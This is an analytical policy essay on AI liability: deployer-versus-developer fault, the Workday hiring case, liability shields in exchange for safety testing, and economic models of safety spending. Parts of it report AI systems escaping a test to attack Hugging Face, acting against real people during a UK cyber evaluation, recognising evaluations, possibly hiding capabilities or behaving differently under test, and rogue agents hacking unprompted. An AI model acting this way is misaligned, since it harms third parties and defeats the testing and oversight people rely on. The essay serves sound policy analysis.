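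| The bank had indemnified the developer | $0 | $100,000 | $0 |

The two results under the RISE Act differ because the bill does not specify how a jury should treat the immune developer's share of the fault. If state law lets jurors assign 40% of the fault to the developer, the customer loses that part of her compensation. A legislature that wanted deployers to cover the developer's share would have to make them liable for the whole award.

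Colorado's AI law would govern this advice only if it counted as a decision about her access to a financial service. It would apply if the bank used the model to score mortgage applications and unlawfully turned her down because of a disability. If the loss and division of fault were the same, and the developer had marketed the model for lending, the developer would bear $40,000 even if the bank had agreed to indemnify it. If the developer's documents had ruled out lending, it would owe nothing under that law.

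### *Mobley v. Workday* reaches the vendor

In the most important case in the other direction, a job applicant sued the software vendor instead of the employers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants with software from Workday. All of them rejected him, often within minutes. In 2023 he sued Workday, alleging discrimination.

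Federal employment law covers employers and "any agent" of an employer. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco accepted that Workday could be such an agent. She reasoned that its software was "participating in the decisionmaking process" by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. Chang (2026) notes in *Algorithm as Agent* that Lin saw nothing in the discrimination statutes to distinguish delegating work to software from delegating it to a person.

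An agent acts under someone else's control. Chang argues that employers have enough control over Workday's software to meet this legal requirement, even though they cannot inspect how it reaches its results, because they can switch features off, audit the results, overrule individual decisions or cancel the contract. By the same argument, employers would struggle to escape responsibility by blaming the software.

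According to *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026), the court's rulings cover what Workday's own AI does, but not screening on criteria an employer chose. An employer that tells the software to reject anyone without a degree must defend that rule, but Workday may have to explain why its software learned to mark down people with career gaps. *The Workday AI litigation moves forward* (Fellows, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Lin allowed a disability claim based on that kind of indirect signal to proceed.

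Nobody has yet proved that the software discriminates. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and on 10 November Workday asked Lin to stop them from suing as a group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes the company calling itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Lin will hear the applicants' request for a full class action on 9 March 2027.

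Making the vendor liable would not necessarily relieve deployers of liability. Smith, Gambrell & Russell's *AI Hiring Tools Under Fire* reports that the court ordered Workday to hand over its list of customers, and warns of claims against those employers and disputes over indemnities.

The ruling may also not apply to frontier developers. Workday sells software made for screening job applicants. Chang distinguishes vendors that take part in the decision from those that only supply a tool, such as a database with no scoring feature. A developer that licensed a general model to a company like Workday would be harder to describe as the employer's agent. Careful testing would not be a complete defence for a vendor, because the main claims concern the effect on groups of applicants, regardless of intent.

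A German court took a similar view of responsibility in June 2026, when it held Google liable for its AI search summaries. Schneier (2026) reports in *AI and Liability* that the court rejected Google's argument that users can check the answers themselves. Google had both developed the AI and published the results, so the court did not have to choose between a developer and a deployer. But the ruling suggests that a general notice about AI errors may not move responsibility to the reader.

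### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should often place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That party then has a reason to take precautions, and society spends less in total on accidents and their prevention.

Suppose 500 banks use the model that misreads dates. The developer could correct the flaw once for $1 million. If each bank instead spent $20,000 on checks to catch it, the total would be $10 million, and some banks would probably still miss it. The developer should therefore bear the cost of correcting the flaw. But if one bank gave the model out-of-date customer records, the bank could correct them far more cheaply than a developer that had never seen them.

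Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) conclude in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that companies that modify someone else's model may lack the access or information to find the risks they create, but that the original developer cannot predict every modification. They expect rules for original developers to be necessary. They think direct duties for companies that modify models may also be warranted where those companies can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level, but say this question needs more work. A deployer that uses a model without modifying it is even less able to repair it than a company that modifies it.

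It matters where the law first puts the cost, even though a defender of free contracting could argue that banks will pay developers to accept the liability if developers can fix the model more cheaply. A bank that has never seen the test results does not know enough to price the risk, and people outside the contract, such as the hospital patient, cannot bargain with anyone.

Some liability for deployers is still useful. A large bank that expects to pay for a model's errors may refuse to buy it without seeing the test results, and a developer with many such customers might start to share them. Small deployers lack that influence. A sensible rule would therefore hold developers responsible for flaws in the model and deployers for how they use it, much as the *Mobley* rulings do. A deployer should take on more responsibility for a known flaw only after the developer has told it enough to act.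 European law already requires developers to inform companies that build on their models, although it does not guarantee them the full test results.

### The argument over rogue agents

This division is hardest to apply when an AI agent does something that neither company wanted. The main federal hacking law requires intent, which is difficult to prove if an agent breaks into a computer on its own. The law professor Gabriel Weil warned in October 2026 that agents could do things that would be crimes for a person, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

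Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". But the administration has not proposed a law making them liable. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Eastland that it is still unsettled whether developers must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share responsibility for what they tell the models to do.

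One bill in Congress, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, could make both developers and the operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Developers would be liable if they failed to place reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. A government cyber test would be important evidence under that standard, because it could show what the model could do and whether its limits worked.

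Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for people who have no contract with a developer to sue it. The draft would hold developers responsible even if they took reasonable care. A good test result would then be no defence, but developers would still have a financial reason to find and fix dangerous flaws.

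The AI LEAD Act would direct most claims at developers. According to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, a deployer would be liable if it substantially modified or intentionally misused the system. In other cases, the deployer could seek dismissal from the lawsuit if the developer was available and solvent, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). The bill also has a section on "unconscionable liability limitations", so its sponsors evidently expect developers to try to avoid liability through contracts.

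That arrangement, which is close to the reverse of the RISE Act, protects the deployer when a developer is able to pay and keeps the deployer in the case when none is. The Future of Life Institute has drafted a state bill that would instead allow joint and several liability, which lets an injured person collect full compensation from any responsible company. The EU's Product Liability Directive does the same.

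## Would trading liability for testing make AI safer?

A legal shield in return for testing would probably make AI safer only if passing the test required more care than developers already take to avoid lawsuits. Today's government tests require no particular level of care, so a full shield for taking one would probably make AI less safe. A cap on damages for developers that pass a demanding test is easier to defend, but the developers most likely to neglect safety would have little reason to volunteer for the test.

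### The case for a bargain

Ball (2025) proposed the best-known version of this trade in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, which sponsored California's SB 813. Under the framework, a government commission would license private bodies to write safety and security standards. A developer could choose to join one of these bodies, which would audit the developer once a year. In return, nobody could sue the developer in tort over harm others caused by misusing its models.

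Under Ball's proposal, the patient in the hospital case would lose her claim against the developer because a criminal misused the model, but other claims would remain open. If a developer's own agent escaped from a test and defrauded strangers, the victims could still sue, so the shield would not have covered OpenAI for its agent's attack on Hugging Face. People could also sue under consumer-protection and civil rights statutes. A developer would lose the shield if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if it stopped meeting the private body's standards.

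Ball objects to lawsuits mainly because judges and juries with no expertise would write the first rules for frontier AI, in whatever order accidents brought cases to them. One bad ruling could set American developers back by months. Most tort claims end in dismissal or settlement, so they give other companies little guidance. Lawyers also have good reason to sue the richest company involved. If Manus, an agent that a Chinese start-up built with models from Alibaba and Anthropic, harmed someone, Anthropic would be the easiest target even if it deserved little of the blame.

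Ball also doubts that courts can sensibly limit a developer's responsibility for misuse. A company is normally liable only for harm it could foresee, but a developer can foresee that people will use a general-purpose intelligence for almost anything. American law does not make phone companies pay for what fraudsters say on the phone, and Ball thinks AI developers deserve similar treatment. The comparison is imperfect because a developer's model may write the attack code, whereas a phone company does not write the fraudster's script. The developer can also train the model to refuse. Ball acknowledges that many older industries of this kind are heavily regulated, but AI developers could opt out of the regulation Ball proposes, which those industries cannot do with theirs.

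Ball proposes the private bodies because regulators are slow. The idea comes largely from Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), they proposed that governments set the outcomes they want and license several private regulators to achieve them. The regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, but not by accepting worse results. For example, one might send inspectors while another used AI to monitor models continuously, but both would have to keep successful attacks below the same limit.

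Hadfield and Clark's *Regulatory Markets* (2023) describes a system in which governments require companies to sign up with a private regulator, which may have the power to fine them. Ball's scheme is voluntary, and developers could withdraw, as he explains in Hyperdimensional's *putting private governance into action*, so it needs a reward for taking part, which the liability shield provides. The Reason Foundation, in *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety*, liked that the bargain was predictable and voluntary, but urged lawmakers to be careful about who certifies that companies are making a genuine effort.

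Developers would prefer a lenient private body. To discourage this, Ball would let the government cancel a negligent body's licence, and every developer that had joined it would then lose its liability shield. This would give careful developers a reason to avoid lax bodies. But if most of the industry had joined the same one, officials might hesitate to remove protection from all those companies at once.

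### The case against

Opponents of the bargain think it would remove the main reason for developers to do more safety work than the certifier requires. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) notes that experts disagree widely about how dangerous AI is. Officials have to settle that disagreement before they can write rules in advance. Liability avoids this problem because what a developer owes depends on how much harm its models cause. An approval also gives a company little reason to keep improving its product afterwards, whereas the threat of a lawsuit lasts as long as people use the product.

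This argument is strongest for bystanders such as the hospital patient, who cannot negotiate with the developer or switch to a competitor as a deployer can. Weil and Arnold (2025), in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, would let developers and their customers divide liability between themselves by contract, but would preserve liability to third parties. They add that a safe harbour for light measures, such as publishing information or hiring an outside evaluator, would be historically unusual.

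The California Senate Judiciary Committee expected certification to produce a "check-the-box" approach to safety, because a certified developer would have little financial reason to keep looking for new risks. In the committee's example, a certified companion chatbot encourages someone to commit suicide and the family cannot sue, even though another bill before the committee would have given such families that right. Teachout (2026), in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law*, complains more broadly that AI companies warn of catastrophe while asking for exemptions from ordinary law, including the laws against collusion.

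Victims would also go unpaid. Ball notes that only about half of the money courts award in tort cases reaches victims, with the rest going to lawyers and administration. In a federal compensation programme for vaccine injuries, about 85% reaches them. The difference is a good argument for a compensation fund, but Ball's framework does not include one, so the hospital patient would receive nothing from the developer.

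However, Weil's own account of negligence law suggests that a shield would weaken deterrence less than its critics fear. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk or speeding, not whether a lighter car would have been safer or whether the trip was worth the risk. Weil expects courts to be equally narrow about AI, asking whether a developer used established safety methods rather than whether it should have built the model at all. Weil therefore prefers strict liability, and helped to design a Rhode Island bill that would make the developer pay when an AI system wrongs an innocent person and neither the user nor any company that modified the system could have foreseen it.

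Lawsuits also do little to encourage research that helps everyone. A developer that discovers a better way to control AI bears the full cost of the work, while its competitors share the benefit. A supporter of liability concedes this in a post on the Institute for Law & AI's website. Ball's private bodies might help by passing safety information between developers that might otherwise fear breaking antitrust law by sharing it directly.

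The AI policy researcher Anton Leicht raises a different problem in The Dispatch's *Don’t Outsource AI Governance Just Yet*. A shield attracts developers only while they fear that courts will treat them unfairly. If legislators made the law clearer and fairer to careful developers, fewer would join, so the scheme's supporters would have a reason to leave the law as it is. Leicht also doubts that lawsuits frighten people who believe they are about to transform the world. If he is right, this weakens both Weil's case for liability and Ball's hope that a shield will change how developers behave.

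### What a shield does to spending on safety

The economist Steven Shavell developed a simple model of this choice in the 1980s. A company spends x on safety. The chance of an accident is p(x), which falls as spending rises, and the accident would cause harm of H. A company that must pay for all the harm chooses x to minimise its total expected cost:

x + p(x)H

It keeps spending until another dollar on safety would save less than a dollar of expected harm.

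Suppose a flaw in a model could cause $1 billion of harm at hospitals. The table shows the total expected cost, in millions of dollars, for three developers. The first always pays for the harm. The second pays in only 40% of cases, because victims often cannot prove which model was involved. The third has only $150 million available for damages and would go bankrupt before paying the rest.

| Safety spending | Chance of the accident | Always pays in full | Pays in 40% of cases | Has only $150 million |
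|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 100 | 40 | 15 |
| 10 | 5% | 60 | 30 | 17.5 |
| 20 | 3% | 50 | 32 | 24.5 |
| 30 | 1.5% | 45 | 36 | 32.3 |
| 40 | 1% | 50 | 44 | 41.5 |

The developer that always pays bears the whole cost of an accident, so it spends $30 million, which is also the best amount for society. The one that often escapes payment spends $10 million, and the one with few assets spends nothing.

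If passing a test gives a developer complete immunity from liability, how much it spends on safety depends on how much safety work it must do to pass.

| Developer | No shield | $10 million to pass | $20 million to pass | $40 million to pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always pays in full | Spends $30 million | Falls to $10 million | Falls to $20 million | Rises to $40 million |
| Pays in 40% of cases | Spends $10 million | Stays at $10 million | Rises to $20 million | Refuses the test and stays at $10 million |
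| Has only $150 million | Spends nothing | Rises to $10 million | Refuses the test and spends nothing | Refuses the test and spends nothing |

The same easy test makes the developer with few assets more careful and makes the developer that always pays damages less careful. A shield raises spending on safety if lawsuits are a weak threat and passing the test takes somewhat more than the developer would have done anyway. But a developer that has little to fear from lawsuits will not do much to escape them. The one with few assets expects to lose only $15 million without a shield, so it will not spend $20 million to get one.

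A very hard test can also be wasteful. When the first developer raises its spending from $30 million to $40 million, the extra $10 million prevents only $5 million of expected harm.

In the first table, even a careful developer may have to pay. If negligence law worked perfectly, a developer that spent $30 million would have taken reasonable care and owe nothing. It would then refuse any test that cost more than $30 million to pass, which illustrates Leicht's point. Under strict liability, as in the proposed CLAIM Act, legislators could ask for more in return for a liability shield.

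Frontier developers probably resemble the second developer in most cases, because causation is hard to prove, and the third in a large enough disaster. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell argued that lawsuits work well where companies understand the risks better than officials do, and regulation works better where companies could not pay for the harm or might never face a lawsuit. Both descriptions fit AI, and Shavell recommended using liability and regulation together in such cases, which supports testing developers without shielding them from liability.

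### Evidence from polluters and pilots

One assumption of the model is that safety testing is honest. The law in the Indian state of Gujarat required many industrial plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and these audits were often dishonest. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the state's regulator at 473 plants. About half of the plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other engineers to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

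Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when 59% actually did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the limit. The plants they audited then cut pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction coming from the dirtiest plants.

The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment does not show how much each one helped. It is still a strong warning against letting developers choose and pay whoever decides their legal protection. Leicht draws a similar lesson from the credit-rating agencies that gave good ratings to risky loans before the 2008 financial crisis. AI may also be harder to audit than pollution. An engineer can go back to a chimney and repeat a measurement, but two competent teams can reach different conclusions about the same model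 because they asked it different questions.

The best evidence in favour of limiting liability comes from small aircraft. Since 1994, the General Aviation Revitalization Act has barred most claims against the manufacturer once a plane is 18 years old. In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, Helland and Tabarrok (2012) examined what happened when planes reached that age. Most of the manufacturer's liability ended at once, but the planes had barely changed. The chance of an accident fell by about 14%, and there were signs that pilots and owners became more careful, as one would expect of people who could usually no longer sue the manufacturer.

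AI deployers might respond in the same way. A bank that could not recover its losses from a developer would have more reason to check a model's answers. But the hospital patient could not have prevented the cyberattack, and Ball's shield would still bar her claim. The aircraft law protects people in a similar position by not barring claims from anyone who was outside the plane, such as a person on the ground.

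The study also provides little evidence about how a shield changes manufacturers' behavior, because the manufacturers had designed and built these planes at least 18 years earlier. An AI developer would get its shield while still selling and updating its model. The medical device studies are more relevant to that situation, and they suggest that companies take more care when they fear lawsuits.

### Can today's AI tests bear legal weight?

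CAISI's tests concentrate on national security, and even there they can miss a great deal. Suppose testers try 100 times to get attack code from a model and fail every time. The true success rate could still be about 3%, because at that rate all 100 attempts would fail about one time in 20. If criminals made 10,000 attempts, about 300 would succeed. To be equally confident that the rate was below 1 in 10,000, the testers would need about 30,000 attempts, all of them failures. Criminals may also think of methods that the testers never tried.

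Models also change after testing. Ball observes that developers update them almost weekly, yet proposes a yearly audit. Ball would regulate the company instead of each model, since a company's management and security practices change more slowly. That is reasonable, but a bad update from a well-run company can still hurt people. Ball and Weil both contributed to the audit proposal by Brundage and colleagues, which combines periodic reviews of a company with extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents. Automated monitoring would track faster changes.

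A newer problem is that models often suspect they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that in 96% of cases in pre-release testing, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as intended. Good behaviour from a model that suspects a test is weak evidence of how it will behave when it does not, although the suspicion does not prove that it would behave worse.

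An AI model could behave differently under test than in normal use, as some Volkswagen diesel cars did. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that it had fitted the cars with software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution until the test was over. Its engineers did this deliberately, but an AI model could do something similar without its developer intending it. A law that removed liability protection only for fraud would still protect the developer in that case.

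A model might also hide what it can do. Writing working attack code in a test shows that it has that ability, but if it doesn't produce any, the testers may have prompted it poorly or the model may have held back. Tests are therefore better at proving that a model is dangerous than that it is safe, and a law that grants immunity for a clean result relies on the weaker kind of evidence.

*Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on 25 expert interviews to study how AI systems may become harder to audit before release, monitor in use and investigate after an incident. If investigators cannot work out why an agent caused harm, claimants will also struggle to prove negligence. Legislators might then want to rely more on testing just as the tests become less reliable.

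Problems at the testing body can also interrupt testing. During one of the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests, AI agents acted against real people, which was not part of their task. According to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests while it tightened controls on internet access, added live monitoring and reviewed how it designs tests. It reported the incident in August and resumed most testing around the start of October. If legal protection had depended on those tests, developers would have had to delay their models or release them without that protection, and they would probably have pressed for a waiver.

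Private testers could add capacity, but they still lack agreed procedures. The Business Software Alliance also objected that California's plan did too little to ensure that state-approved verifiers were competent. Their competence would matter more under a liability shield, because a bad audit could then cause injured people to lose their claims.

### Terms that would make a shield safer

A legislature that still wanted to offer protection should require developers to pass a test. Illinois's SB 3444 would have rewarded them just for agreeing to be tested. In the hospital case, the test might allow at most 5 successful attacks in 100 attempts. The developer would fail with 30 and pass after adding the filter that cut the number to 2. Developers would be tempted to train their models only to do well on the test, so testers would have to keep some tasks secret and change them often.

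The protection should cover only the version that passed and end after a fixed period or a significant change to the model. If it lasted six months, it would have ended before the attack on the hospital, which came a year after the test. But losing protection as soon as they changed the model could discourage developers from fixing an urgent security flaw. The law could let protection continue for 30 days after such a fix while testers examined the new version.

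A safe harbour should not cover a danger that the developer knew about and did not fix. Utah's data-breach law already makes this exception. The exception depends on evidence that a danger exists, which is what tests are best at providing, but it also gives developers a reason to avoid learning about dangers. The law would therefore have to give testers enough access and time, and require the developer's managers to read the full report.

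A cap on damages can be safer than immunity because the developer still has something to lose. Suppose the developer that always pays could get a cap of $700 million by passing a test that required only $10 million of safety work. Its expected cost would be $45 million if it spent only that minimum, but $40.5 million if it spent $30 million on safety. It would therefore spend the $30 million, as it did without a cap, and it would still have a reason to join. Victims of the $1 billion accident would recover 70% of their losses. With a cap of $300 million, the developer would spend only the minimum.

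The cap would need to be backed by insurance, as under the SAFETY Act, because some developers could not pay $700 million. If an insurer based its premiums on risk, the developer with few assets would also do best to spend $30 million on safety. But its total expected cost would rise from $15 million to $40.5 million, so it would never volunteer, and the insurance would have to be compulsory. Weil and Arnold warn that insurance cannot replace liability, because companies have no reason to insure against claims nobody can bring, and premiums would no longer reflect the risk.

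Ball suggests another limit, which would shield developers only from claims over accidents below a threshold, such as $500 million of property damage. SB 3444 would have done the reverse, protecting developers only from claims over the largest disasters. Ball's version is better for safety because it keeps the threat of lawsuits where the harm would be greatest, but it is worse for people with smaller claims, which a developer could easily afford to pay.

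Testers should publish their main findings, leaving out details that would help criminals. Deployers could then choose safer models, and outsiders could notice if a tester passed everyone. Anthropic proposed something similar in June 2026, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Under Anthropic's plan, evaluators would publish a review of each developer's risk report, including whether they disagreed with its conclusions and whether the developer had removed too much from the public version. Anthropic also suggested government or pooled funding for evaluators. The Gujarat experiment supports that idea, and suggests going further by assigning evaluators at random and having a second team check some of their work.

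Legislators could also require testing without offering anything in return, as a coalition of child-welfare and technology groups argued during the debate on SB 813. In the example above, a compulsory test that took $20 million of safety work to pass would raise spending to $20 million at the two less careful developers. The developer that always pays would keep spending $30 million, because it could still face a lawsuit. No voluntary shield in the second table keeps safety spending this high at all three developers.

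As a supporter of Ball's framework could point out, compulsory rules are harder to pass and slower to update, and might drive small developers out of business. But a legislature could keep the tests compulsory and let private bodies update them, as Hadfield and Clark proposed. The Illinois legislature has also passed compulsory audits with the support of OpenAI and Anthropic. The case for a shield is stronger where legislators cannot agree to require testing, or where they want developers to do more than the law could reasonably demand of the whole industry.
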